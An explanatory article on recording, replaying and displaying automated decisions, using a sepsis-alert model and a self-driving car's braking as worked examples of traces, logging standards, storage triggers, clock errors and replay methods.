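# Explainability dashboards for clinical and vehicle AI: recording, replaying and displaying automated decisions

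## What the dashboards show and who reads them

An explainability dashboard is a screen on which a person can follow how software got from sensor data to a particular decision. Hospitals use these dashboards alongside software that warns when a patient is deteriorating or sets a dose. Operators of driverless vehicles have them in the control room, in the car and in the engineering office. All of them draw on telemetry, the time-stamped data that a running system sends or stores about its inputs, internal states and outputs. A decision trace links the telemetry of one decision, from the sensor readings through the intermediate results to the output, and adds what people then did. Two examples, one from an emergency department and one from a road, illustrate what a trace has to contain.

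### From a fever to an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software to detect it. One such product, the Epic Sepsis Model, is built into the electronic health record. Its maker, Epic Systems, counted 731 hospitals using version 2 in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

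When a patient arrives with a fever, nurses and monitors enter heart rate, temperature and blood pressure, and the laboratory later adds a blood count. Every 15 minutes, the sepsis prediction software computes a new score between 0 and 100. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe how a large set of small decision trees produces this score from 66 inputs. Once the score rises above a threshold chosen by the health system, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. The score ranks patients by risk but is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis.

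The threshold matters as much as the score. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of septic patients at each of four US health systems: 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. A score of 30 would therefore raise an alert at the first two but not at the others. Each site had also refitted the model to its own past patients, so the same score is not exactly equivalent across sites. Missing alerts need tracing too. On Epic's advice, the study discarded first-hour scores when no blood count had come back, which removed 30% of the septic encounters at Michigan from the analysis.

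At UC San Diego, a sepsis prediction model called COMPOSER sends its alerts to emergency nurses. The commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* describes how the nurse sees the risk score beside the inputs that weighed most and picks from a standard set of responses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that over half of the responses were a promise to notify a physician immediately. Their regression on patients who turned out to have sepsis estimated that, for an example 80-year-old man, the time from triage to antibiotics was 7.7 hours after that response and 14.5 hours after "No Infection Suspected". Nurses may well have chosen "No Infection Suspected" for patients who looked less ill, so the gap can't be attributed to the response alone. But a record that ended at the alert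 would omit the nurse's response, the step where these patients' care diverged.

### From a camera image to the brakes

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Suppose an ADS is driving a car at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. Cameras capture images, and lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical sequence that follows. A perception module detects and classifies the pedestrian and estimates her position and speed. A prediction module forecasts her path over the next several seconds. A planner chooses the car's own path and speed so that it stops short of her, and a control layer turns that trajectory into a brake command.

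At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second, and with firm braking (6 m/s²) it needs about 16 metres to stop. That leaves roughly one second between the first image and the pressure on the brakes, compared with 15 minutes between the sepsis model's scores.

Logs need to include predicted paths as well as what the car detected, because the paths often explain its decision. *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's guidance for the automotive sector, shows a left turn with two other cars in view. The nearer car looks dangerous, but it will clear the crossing point before the automated vehicle gets there. The farther car may arrive at the same moment as the automated vehicle. Someone who saw only boxes around the two cars would probably think the automated vehicle braked for the nearer one.

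### Separate modules, single networks and software that acts alone

Engineers build each module in the sequence above separately, and each produces output a person can read, such as an object's position, a forecast path or a planned trajectory. An investigator can therefore ask whether the perception module missed the pedestrian or the prediction module forecast that she would stop at the kerb. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* lists easier debugging among the advantages of the modular design.

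An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path or command without separately built perception and planning modules. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes, as an example, a network that takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command and outputs the driving action directly. Everything between input and output is numbers with no agreed meaning. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists fewer components as an advantage of these systems and lack of interpretability as a major difficulty.

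In practice, modular and end-to-end designs overlap. Many influential end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate results such as maps of occupied space, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). They are end-to-end because developers train the parts together, around the final driving behaviour. Other developers have the network learn side tasks such as object detection or depth estimation, partly so that people can interpret it. A dashboard can display the results of these side tasks, but it may draw a correct box around a pedestrian when the part of the network that set the path relied on something else. Such a display lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Modular systems have the same problem on a smaller scale, since the perception module is usually a neural network itself.

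In medicine, the dividing line is whether a person has to act before anything happens to the patient. Clinical decision support, such as the sepsis alert, is software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation about a patient. Its trace has to include the clinician's response, because the clinician makes the treatment decision. An automated insulin pump is closer to the braking car in this respect. It reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and changes the dose without waiting for approval, so the person's only role is to notice problems and interrupt it. The pump's trace has to include both the dose commanded and the dose delivered.

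### The readers

Several kinds of people read the records of the braking car and the septic patient, at different times and for different purposes. The most developed attempt to classify these readers is standard 7001-2021 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which IEEE (2022) lists as active. IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that the standard covers both vehicles with automated driving systems and medical recommender systems. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the five groups: users, people who validate or certify a system, investigators, expert advisors in litigation or administrative proceedings, and the broader public.

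The table sets six readers of dashboards against those groups. The times are rough orders of magnitude and do not come from the standard.

| Reader | Time for one decision | Question | Group in IEEE 7001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | Seconds to minutes, between other patients | Is this patient really getting worse, and what needs doing now? | Users |
| Remote operator | Seconds to minutes, often starting mid-event | What is the vehicle facing, and what should it do next? | Users |
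| Occupant | Seconds | Why did the car do that, and is it safe to stay in it? | Users |
| Analyst | Hours to weeks, across many decisions | Is this error a single case or a pattern? | None |
| Crash investigator | Months | What happened, in what order, and what caused it? | Investigators |
| Regulator | Months before approval, and again after incidents | Does the evidence show that the system is safe enough? | Certifiers |

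The standard's "users" differ too much for one screen to serve them all. Boussina and colleagues report from their own experience that an emergency physician may care for up to 15 to 20 patients at a time, which leaves little time to read about any one score. A remote operator may advise a vehicle that keeps driving itself (remote assistance) or steer and brake it (remote driving), in which case a display that lags by a second is a hazard. The vehicle's occupant may have no controls at all.

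The analyst, who works for the hospital, the vehicle operator or the software maker, does not belong to any of the five groups. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of the draft standard by people who worked on it, treats designers, developers and operators as those who apply the standard and reserves the groups for those who benefit from it. Omeiza and Kunze give developers and technicians their own class among the readers of vehicle explanations. That seems better for dashboards, because analysts are the most likely to spot a recurring error.

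The standard defines levels of transparency for each group, from 0 (none) to 5. In the draft, a user manual meets level 1 for users, an interactive simulation level 2, and a function that answers "why did you just do that?" level 3. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a car with a good manual but no data recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that a bare claim of compliance is therefore misleading.

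### Record, replay and reason

People use the word "explainability" to mean a stored record of what happened, a recomputation of it, or a reason for it. Replay means showing or recomputing a past decision from its record. Recomputing is much more demanding because it requires the same software and inputs. A reason is an explanation of why the model produced its output. One common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output.

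If the sepsis software raises an alert at 3 a.m. with a score of 31, three hospitals might have different records of it in the morning.

- Hospital A stored the score, the time and the nurse's response. It did not store the input values as they stood at 3 a.m., and the vendor has since refitted the model. It has a record, but it cannot run the decision again and has no reason to give.
- Hospital B kept the inputs and a frozen copy of the model, but nobody logged what appeared on the ward's screens. Its staff can compute 31 again. They cannot tell whether an alert went out or whether anyone saw it.
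- At Hospital C the alert box listed high lactate and low blood pressure as the main contributors, and the software saved nothing when the nurse closed it. There was a reason for half a minute. There is now no record of it and nothing to recompute.

Cars have mostly been in the position of Hospital A. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle motion and restraint data around a crash. The IEEE Standards Association has complained that when driverless cars had only these recorders, the data showed what went wrong but not why. Newer rules also require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records when an ADS was in control and, in some versions, what it detected and commanded.

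The draft of IEEE 7001 partly reflects this distinction in its levels for accident investigators, each of which includes the ones below it. Level 1 requires a recorder that can play back the scene around the machine before and during an accident. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs. Level 3 adds the system's high-level decisions, in a standard format. Level 4 is the first to require the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools to visualise the log. In the abridged form that Winfield and colleagues print, no level requires that an investigator be able to run the decision again, which is a gap for software whose behaviour changes with every refit.

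There is also a case for keeping explanations separate from logs. Members of the group that drafted the standard disagreed over whether a system should supply an explanation or just the log, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors. This concern is greatest when no human saw what happened. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) discusses the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone and there are no eyewitnesses. The vehicle's account of what it detected and which road rules it acted on would be one of the few clues. An investigator would be better off with raw data than with a plausible story composed afterwards and no log to check it against.

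### Why trust does not measure oversight

The clinician, the remote operator and sometimes the occupant see a decision while there is still time to change it. For them, the purpose of a display is oversight, which is a person's ability to notice a wrong automated decision and correct or stop it in time. An occupant who understands why the car failed to brake but has no brake pedal lacks oversight because they cannot intervene.

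Noticing depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, a remote operator who connects to a stopped car might need to see a cyclist, understand that the car is waiting for her, and anticipate that she is about to turn. Omeiza observes that in-car displays sometimes show the perceived scene and the planned path but do not answer "why" questions. These displays help viewers perceive the scene and, to some extent, anticipate what comes next, but viewers have to work out for themselves why the car is acting as it is.

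Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, works against all of this. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Explanations do not guarantee this. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model, and they list this among the unsolved problems of their standard.

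Omeiza and Kunze describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that an automated system will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty. A person can hold that attitude just as firmly when the system is wrong. Omeiza and Kunze also report that researchers on automated driving have mostly judged explanations through user studies, with aims such as trust and confidence.

At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of the hospital stays that the Epic model flagged went on to sepsis. At that rate, 200 flagged stays include 29 sepsis cases and 171 false alarms. A nurse who trusts the software and escalates all 200 catches the 29 cases but none of the false alarms. A nurse who distrusts it and dismisses all 200 is right 85.5% of the time but misses the 29 sepsis cases. Neither is exercising oversight, and a questionnaire about trust or satisfaction would not reveal this. Someone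 has to count separately how often people follow correct outputs and how often they reject wrong ones.

Usage figures mislead in the same way. In Boussina and colleagues' study of COMPOSER, nurses closed 5.9% of alerts without giving any response. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* treats this figure as the share of alerts that nurses dismissed, and calls it a sign of remarkable buy-in. But nurses who rejected an alert by answering "No Infection Suspected" were counted as having responded. The study also reported mortality of 9.5% with the alert, against a projected 11.4% without it, in a before-and-after comparison without randomisation. That result matters more to patients than any rating of a screen. The study did not examine the alert's effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, where the nurses' ability to overrule it would have shown.

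## What must be recorded for a decision to be traceable

An investigator needs eight kinds of data to trace the car's braking or the sepsis alert from sensor to outcome, and each provides information that the other seven do not.

| Link in the trace | Braking car | Sepsis alert | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Camera images, lidar returns | Monitor readings, laboratory results | Was there any sign of the danger in the data? |
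| Clock and calibration | Capture time, camera angle | Measurement time, device settings | Where was the pedestrian at that moment? How old was the blood count? |
| Preprocessing | Resized images, dropped frames | Unit conversions, filled-in values | Did the model receive a measurement or a substitute? |
| Software and model version | Network weights, map, settings | Model, local refit, alert threshold | Which software decided, and is it still running? |
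| Intermediate outputs | Detected objects, forecast paths, confidence | Calculated trends, such as falling blood pressure | Which step went wrong? |
| Final output | Brake command | Score, alert | What did the system decide? |
| Display | Remote operator's screen | Alert text and listed reasons | Could the person have noticed the error? |
| Human response | Override, advice or nothing | Nurse's answer, antibiotics | Did the person correct the error, miss it or cause it? |

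Calibration is easy to overlook because it rarely changes. Suppose a garage replaces a windscreen and leaves the camera behind it turned by one degree. The software will then place a pedestrian 30 metres away half a metre to one side of her true position, which may put her on the pavement instead of the road. The images look normal, so an investigator can find the fault only by comparing the camera's real angle with the one the software used.

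Missing values cause a similar problem in hospitals. A patient who has just arrived has no lactate result, but the model may need a number. Some software carries forward the last result, and some substitutes a typical value. If the log stores only the number, readers can't tell a filled-in value from a measured one. Each value therefore needs a flag (measured, carried forward or substituted) and the time of the original measurement.

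A version number alone does not identify the software, since Wong and colleagues' four sites ran the same version with different refits and thresholds. For a car, the record should also include the map and the settings.

The record of intermediate outputs should include rejected options. If the perception module gives a 55% chance that an object is a signpost and a 45% chance that it is a pedestrian, a log of only the winning label would omit the 45% chance of a pedestrian. The record should also include what the machine did after the final output. Chapman (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the UK Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends storing the braking and steering that the software requested as well as the vehicle's motion. Comparing the two would show that the planner was not at fault if, for example, the software requested full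 braking but the car slid on ice.

The display is probably the hardest part to record. A server can log that it sent an alert, but the alert may have been hidden behind another window. The best record is a copy of what the screen showed, or enough data to redraw it. The log should also note when a person did nothing, because a blank field could also mean the software failed to save the response.

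### Joining the links

Eight complete logs are of little use if nobody can tell which brake command belongs to which camera image. Giving both records a shared identifier is safer than matching them by time, which is unreliable when a car processes 30 images a second.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that software engineers use mainly to follow requests through web services. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes each unit of work as a "span", with a name, start and end times, its own identifier and that of its parent. All spans of one operation share a trace identifier, and the span without a parent is the root. For the braking car, the root could be one processing cycle, with perception, prediction, planning and control as its children. The identifiers have to travel with the data, and OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains how a short header carries them between services and how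 software can also write them into ordinary logs.

This tree suits a web request better than a driving decision, because a span has only one parent, while a planner combines several cameras, a lidar sweep and forecasts from earlier cycles. For such cases, OpenTelemetry offers "links", which connect a span to any number of others, including spans in other traces. A sepsis score could link to a blood count that the laboratory processed two hours earlier. A span's status field shows whether the software ran without an error, not whether its output was correct, so a perception step that overlooks a pedestrian can still be recorded as running normally.

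Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which modules publish messages on named channels such as "front camera" or "brake command". A recorder saves these messages to a file called a bag. ROS 2, the current generation, uses the MCAP format by default. MCAP files contain the definitions needed to decode their own messages, so they stay readable after the software changes. MCAP also supports sequence numbers, which can reveal lost messages, and attachments such as calibration data. But its message record has no field for identifying the message that caused it. An image and the brake command it led to may be in the same file with nothing to connect them, unless the developers put a shared identifier in the messages themselves.

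Hospitals exchange data using a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), maintained by the organisation Health Level Seven (HL7). FHIR stores each item, such as a test result or a prescription, as a "resource". HL7's *Resource Provenance*, in the draft of FHIR's sixth release, defines a resource that records how other resources came about. It follows a World Wide Web Consortium model made up of activities, the entities they use or produce, and the agents responsible. For the 3 a.m. alert, the activity is the calculation, the agent is the sepsis software, and the entities are the input readings and the resulting score. Together these form a provenance graph, in which one output can have any number of inputs.

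The references in that graph need version numbers. If the laboratory corrects a blood count after the software has used it, a reference without a version number leads to the corrected value instead of the one the software used. Even a versioned reference may not retrieve the item, because HL7 requires the reference to identify the item unambiguously but not to be resolvable.

A second resource, AuditEvent, records who did what to which data and when. According to HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, one of its fields can help track whether anyone acted on a recommendation. HL7 expects the application and the server to log the same event separately, since a missing or contradictory duplicate can reveal a fault. An AuditEvent could show that a nurse's account opened the chart at 3:04, but not whether the alert was on the visible part of the page.

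Neither resource was designed specifically for AI. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide that has gone to ballot but has no official version yet, adds an "AI Provenance" record, which HL7 describes as capturing the model used, its input data and its output. Later working drafts require labels on resources that AI has influenced. Those labels would help a clinician tell whether a person or a model put a number in the chart.

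### Storage, buffers and triggers

A camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels captures about 2.07 million pixels per frame. At 1.5 bytes per pixel, a frame takes 3.1 MB, and 30 frames a second come to about 93 MB/s. Eight such cameras produce 746 MB/s, or 2.7 TB an hour. A car driven for ten hours would produce 27 TB a day, before adding lidar.

The sepsis software needs far less storage. If each of the Epic model's 66 inputs takes 8 bytes, storing all of them every 15 minutes comes to about 51 kB per patient per day. Timestamps and identifiers might multiply that several times, but the total would still be trivial, so the cost of storage is not a good reason for hospitals to discard the inputs.

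Lossless compression methods such as lz4 and zstd, both of which MCAP supports, preserve the original bytes exactly but shrink noisy images only modestly. Video encoders save much more space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. At 1 MB/s per camera, a plausible rate for this resolution, eight cameras need 29 GB an hour instead of 2.7 TB. However, the neural network processed the original images, and the discarded detail may have affected its output, so recomputing the decision from the encoded video may give a different result.

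The other solution is to keep less data. A rolling buffer holds the most recent seconds of data and overwrites the oldest. When a trigger fires, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a few more seconds. Fourteen seconds of uncompressed video from the eight cameras takes about 10 GB. Signals that take up little space can be recorded over a longer period. Chapman recommends recording whether the ADS was active, at two samples a second, from 30 seconds before an event to 30 seconds after it.

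Chapman points out that aircraft, ships and trains have to record continuously. A triggered recorder instead requires someone to decide in advance which events will matter. SAE International, a vehicle standards body, specifies in J3197 that automated-driving data loggers start recording when the vehicle's forward speed changes by more than 0.5 mph within 20 milliseconds, or its sideways speed by that much within 5 milliseconds. Chapman converts these thresholds to about 1.1 g and 4.5 g, and concludes that loggers using them could miss light, moderate and even some fatal crashes.

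A car can hit a pedestrian without reaching the speed-change threshold that triggers recording. If a two-tonne car hits a 75 kg person at 18 km/h, the impact slows the car by about 0.4 mph in total, which is too little to reach the threshold however abrupt the impact is. J3197 has a separate trigger for pedestrian impacts, but it depends on sensors that detect them. Chapman recommends such sensors, such as air-filled tubes behind the body panels, for low-speed vehicles because a vehicle may only graze someone. Chapman also suggests lowering the speed-change threshold to about 0.5 g, subject to checks against normal driving. The firm braking in the earlier example is 0.6 g, so the lower threshold would trigger recording of some near misses and some harmless hard stops.

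Chapman calls crash triggers "lagging measures" and argues for combining them with "leading measures", which detect danger before any harm occurs. Examples include a time to collision below about 1.5 seconds or an unsafe passing distance. Chapman also recommends triggers for a remote operator's override, a sensor fault and a door opening while the vehicle moves. Adding these triggers captures many more events but also produces more false alarms.

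A leading measure such as time to collision can miss the cases an investigator would most want to see, because the car calculates it from the objects it has detected. If the car never detected the pedestrian, there is no time to collision and the trigger doesn't fire. Only a signal independent of the car's perception can catch this, such as a body sensor, a passenger's emergency button or a complaint that arrives before the data is gone. Saving a random sample of ordinary driving would also help. A hospital that logs only alerts makes the equivalent mistake, because it keeps no record of the software's decisions on septic patients it didn't flag.

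Even when a trigger works, the saved data may be sparse. J3197 specifies four annotated images a second from the five seconds before the event. That is 20 images, or 62 MB per camera at full size without compression. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 3.75 metres between images. Chapman also criticises the specification for containing little about the switching on, switching off or handover of automated functions. A severe crash can also destroy the recorder, so Chapman's own list includes a field for whether the recording is complete.

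### Clocks

Suppose the clocks in a car's lidar and camera differ by 100 milliseconds. At 15 m/s the car covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the two sensors' recorded positions for a parked van differ by 1.5 metres. For an oncoming car at the same speed, the difference is 3 metres. A clock error can also make the brake command appear in the log 40 milliseconds before the detection that prompted it, and an investigator may then conclude that the car braked for something else. The recorder should store the measured offset between the clocks so that people can correct the error afterwards.

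Even with perfect clocks, timestamps can refer to different moments. MCAP has a publish time, when a module sent the message, and a log time, when the recorder received it. ROS messages can carry a third timestamp in their own header, usually the moment of capture. An image might be captured at 0 milliseconds, published at 30 and logged at 110 because the disk was busy. None of these times shows when the planner read the image, so the planner has to log that itself. When the publish time is unavailable, the MCAP specification requires the software to copy the log time into its place, so identical times can mean either that there was no delay or that the publish time was missing.

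Correct identifiers do not guarantee correct timestamps. In one of the sample traces in OpenTelemetry's documentation, a step ends four hours after the operation it belongs to, presumably because of a typing error. The identifiers still link the step to the operation correctly, so software that checked only the identifiers would accept both.

In hospitals the gaps are much longer. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 1:10, the laboratory finishes the count at 1:55, and the abnormal result appears in the record at 2:05. The sepsis software computes a low score at 2:00, without that result. An analyst who sorts the data by the time of the draw will think the software had the abnormal count for 50 minutes and still computed a low score. A retrospective test that makes the same mistake, by supplying each result at the time of the draw, gives the model information almost an hour early, so the model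 will seem to predict sepsis sooner than it could on a ward.

FHIR's Provenance resource distinguishes when an activity occurred from when somebody recorded it, although the draft of release 6 makes both fields optional. A trace of a clinical decision must also record when the result became available to the software and, if different, when it became visible to the clinician.

### Tampering, retention and privacy

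Hospitals and vehicle operators hold records that could later be used against them in court, and a checksum gives little protection against deliberate changes to those records. MCAP files use a 32-bit checksum computed from the data. If a file is damaged, the checksum no longer matches. But anyone who edits the file can compute a new checksum or set it to zero, which means that software reading the file should skip the check.

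Cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256 are stronger, since nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. If each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, changing or removing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes its authors' own product for language models and AI agents, which adds SHA-256 hashes to OpenTelemetry traces and stores them in a ledger. An operator who controls both the log and the hashes can rewrite both, so someone else, such as a regulator or an insurer, must hold a copy of the latest hash. A signing key that the operator cannot access would also work. None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

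How long to keep the data depends partly on how long after an event people may need it. A crash investigation takes months, and a hospital may review a death weeks afterwards. Privacy is a reason to keep the data for less time. Eight cameras film the faces and number plates of people who never agreed to it, and a location history reveals where passengers live. Chapman acknowledges that storing locations may conflict with data protection law but recommends it anyway, because investigators need it to understand risk and settle liability. Records of who viewed which data are also sensitive, and HL7 advises tight control over access to AuditEvents.

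Blurring faces protects bystanders but changes the images the network received. A reasonable compromise is to keep the encrypted originals for a limited time, with access only for investigations, and to use blurred copies for everything else. When a video is deleted, its hash can stay in the log to keep the chain intact. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a copy found later matches the original, but nobody can reconstruct the video from it.

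### TRACE, a proposed record for robots

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a design that would build most of this chain into a robot's software. For every detected object, the software stores the confidence in each possible class and the sensor regions that support the detection. A graph then connects these objects to conclusions such as "aisle blocked". For every action, the software logs the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it. A final layer compares the intended behaviour with what the robot did. In one example, a robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away, and the record includes the fact that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

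This would be very useful to an investigator, but the test of it was modest. Temel ran 500 decision cycles in a simulated warehouse and reported that 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed. The simulation included failures at rates Temel chose, among them a 2% chance that the software cut off the reason and a 2.5% chance that it ran out of time to work out the alternative conditions. Temel counts 23 of the 500 records as incomplete. That is 4.6%, very close to the sum of those two rates, so the result mostly reflects the failure rates Temel chose. The count also implies that 95.4% of decisions could be reconstructed, not 98.1%. One scenario has a figure of 96.6%, but each scenario had 100 cycles and each cycle was scored yes or no, so only whole percentages are possible.

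Temel compares TRACE with two feature attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, and gives both much lower scores. Temel did not run either method for the comparison, and instead estimated what each could do in principle. LIME and SHAP were not designed to keep logs, so their low scores for logging are to be expected.

More importantly, no investigator tried to reconstruct a decision from the log. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains an action, some alternatives and a reason, even if the reason is wrong. If the robot mistook a shelf for a worker and the logged reason was "pedestrian detected at 1.5 m", the decision would still count. Temel acknowledges that the records' usefulness to investigators is untested, and plans studies with investigators.

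Storage limits the design too. Temel estimates 2 to 5 KB per decision, or more than 30 petabytes for 100,000 robots over six months, and hopes compression would reduce the total to between 2 and 5 petabytes. An entry that small can't hold even one 3.1 MB camera frame, so it can only point to sensor data that someone has to store separately. Without that data, nobody can check whether an object recorded as a shelf was actually a worker. Temel would also keep full detail for only 24 hours, except for decisions the system has flagged. If a worker reports two days later that a robot brushed past her, and the system didn't flag it at the time, only a summary is left.

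TRACE also needs the robot's modules to expose their detections, beliefs and candidate actions. Temel argues that most robotic software already keeps these for debugging. This is plausible for modular systems, but an end-to-end model may have none to expose.

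## Replaying a recorded decision

An investigator can use the braking car's log to replay the decision in three ways. Playback displays the outputs the software stored at the time. Recomputation feeds the stored inputs to the software again, either to the version that made the decision or to a newer one. In closed-loop simulation, the software drives a simulated car, and each action changes what the simulated sensors pick up next.

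| | Playback | Recomputation | Closed-loop simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Stored detections, forecast paths and commands | Stored sensor data, the software's earlier state, a software version | A starting scene, a software version, models of the car, the sensors and other road users |
| Steps | Put the outputs in time order and draw them | Run the software on each recorded input in turn | Generate sensor data, run the software, move the car, repeat |
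| Output | The decision as it happened | What that version decides from the same data | A new drive, which may end differently |
| Example question | When did the car detect the pedestrian? | Would the new version have detected her sooner? | Would the new version have avoided her? |

People often say "replay" without specifying which of these they mean. *AutoE2E* (2026), which describes an open-source end-to-end driving model from the Autoware Foundation, distinguishes them. Its main benchmark converts stored accelerations and steering curvatures into paths and measures how far those paths are from the one a human driver took. This does not run the model again, so the score would stay the same even if the released model no longer produced those paths. The developers separately report tests that do run the model.

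### Where recomputation stops working

Suppose the recorded car kept a steady speed, but a new software version would brake at 2 m/s². After t seconds, a car running the new version would be ½ × 2 × t² metres behind the recorded one. That is 25 centimetres after half a second, 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two.

By then, the recorded images no longer match what the braking car's camera would record. A pedestrian 30 metres from the recorded camera would be 34 metres from the braking car and look about 12% smaller. A parked van 4 metres ahead would be 8 metres ahead and look half the size. The recorded speed would also be 4 m/s too high. Because these inputs don't reflect the new version's braking, it may brake harder than it would on a road. The recording also doesn't show how other people might have reacted, such as a driver behind who would have had to slow down.

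Recomputation is therefore reliable for the first decision that differs, since both versions would have received the same data up to that point. It becomes progressively less reliable after that. For example, it can show that a new version would have started braking 0.8 seconds earlier, but not how the drive would have ended.

AutoE2E's own tests show that testing on recorded drives can miss failures that appear when the system controls the car. On recorded drives, the baseline version's predicted position three seconds ahead was on average 2.4 metres from where the human driver went. When the same version drove in a closed-loop simulator, it left the road in four of five scenes, 2.5 to 4.1 seconds after taking over, though it hit nothing. The scenes came from different datasets, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

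The developers traced the failure to one input, the car's recent yaw rate (how fast it has been turning). In a recording, that history comes from a human who keeps correcting the steering, but in the simulator it came from the model's own steering, so a slight turn encouraged more turning. To check this, they reran the model on logged data with the yaw-rate history set to zero. The planned path then stayed within about 2° of straight, even where the car had drifted 5° to 10° off its lane in the original run.

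This is a counterfactual replay, in which someone changes one input, keeps the others fixed and checks whether the output changes. It is good evidence that the yaw-rate history affected the planned path, but it does not show that the car would have stayed on the road without that history. Testing that would take another closed-loop run, which the developers list as their next step.

### Simulating what the sensors would have picked up

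A closed-loop simulator has to supply images from places the recorded car never went. According to *Point as Skeleton* (2026), classical simulators such as CARLA draw a scene with computer graphics, and the results often look different from real camera images. Newer systems reconstruct the scene from recordings or generate images with a neural network. *Cam2Sim* (2026) combines the older and newer approaches by turning a recording into a CARLA scenario with reconstructed camera views. Users can then either repeat the recorded trajectory or let the driving software choose its own.

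Reconstruction works best close to the recorded path. Further away, the images can contain blur, gaps, ghostly duplicates and floating shapes, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). For example, the recorded cameras may never have filmed the far side of a parked van. *RECAST* (2026) addresses this for vehicles by generating a complete vehicle from a single logged image, so the simulator can draw it from any side. Its benchmark uses nine recorded scenes with one other vehicle in each and all remaining traffic removed, which is much simpler than a city street.

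OmniDreams generates its images with a neural network. The simulator sends the network the car's planned path and a map with lanes and boxes for other road users. The network produces a short batch of images, the driving software uses them to plan a new path, the simulator moves the car, and the cycle repeats. In NVIDIA's closed-loop comparison, each batch covered 533 milliseconds, and the driving software planned only once per batch. At 50 km/h, a car covers 7.4 metres in that time. If a pedestrian steps out just after a batch begins, the software cannot respond until the next one. This seriously limits the replay of emergencies, because the braking car in the earlier example had only about a second in total.

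A generated image can also look convincing and be wrong. The network may draw an empty pavement behind the van when someone was actually standing there. Developers can still use such images to test software on many similar scenes, but a crash investigator should not treat them as evidence about the original scene.

### Checking the realism of simulated sensors

NVIDIA's developers compared generated and real videos using the Fréchet video distance, a statistical measure of how much two sets of videos differ. In 20-second simulations, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, so the generated videos became less realistic as the simulation went on.

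A video can also look realistic to a person but cause errors in driving software. The developers therefore ran existing detection programs on the generated images to check whether they found lanes and vehicles where the simulator had placed them. The lane detector scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false detections, and the vehicle detector scored 0.40 on a different scale with the same maximum. The published comparison omits these programs' scores on the real footage, so readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from the images rather than the detectors.

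The developers ran four driving policies through 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator. The policies ranked in the same order by number of collisions and road departures in both simulators. The paper calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

That goes too far, because three of the four policies were the same model with four, two and one cameras, which are easy to rank. The fourth was built from OmniDreams itself. Two simulators can also agree on which policy is best and both be wrong about how often it crashes. The comparison included only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded trajectory, where reconstruction is most accurate and generated images are least needed. A more direct check would be to drive a real car along a test track twice, braking only on the second run, and see how well a simulator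 can predict the second recording from the first.

### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

A recomputed decision may differ from the original even if the software and data haven't changed. One cause is the timing of messages between modules. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo et al., 2026) gives an example in which a planner computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the objects in the detector's latest results. In one run, the detector finishes processing image 3 just in time for the command at 40 milliseconds. In another, it takes slightly longer, so the planner uses the results from image 2. If those results lead to a bad command, the fault may disappear when someone repeats the test.

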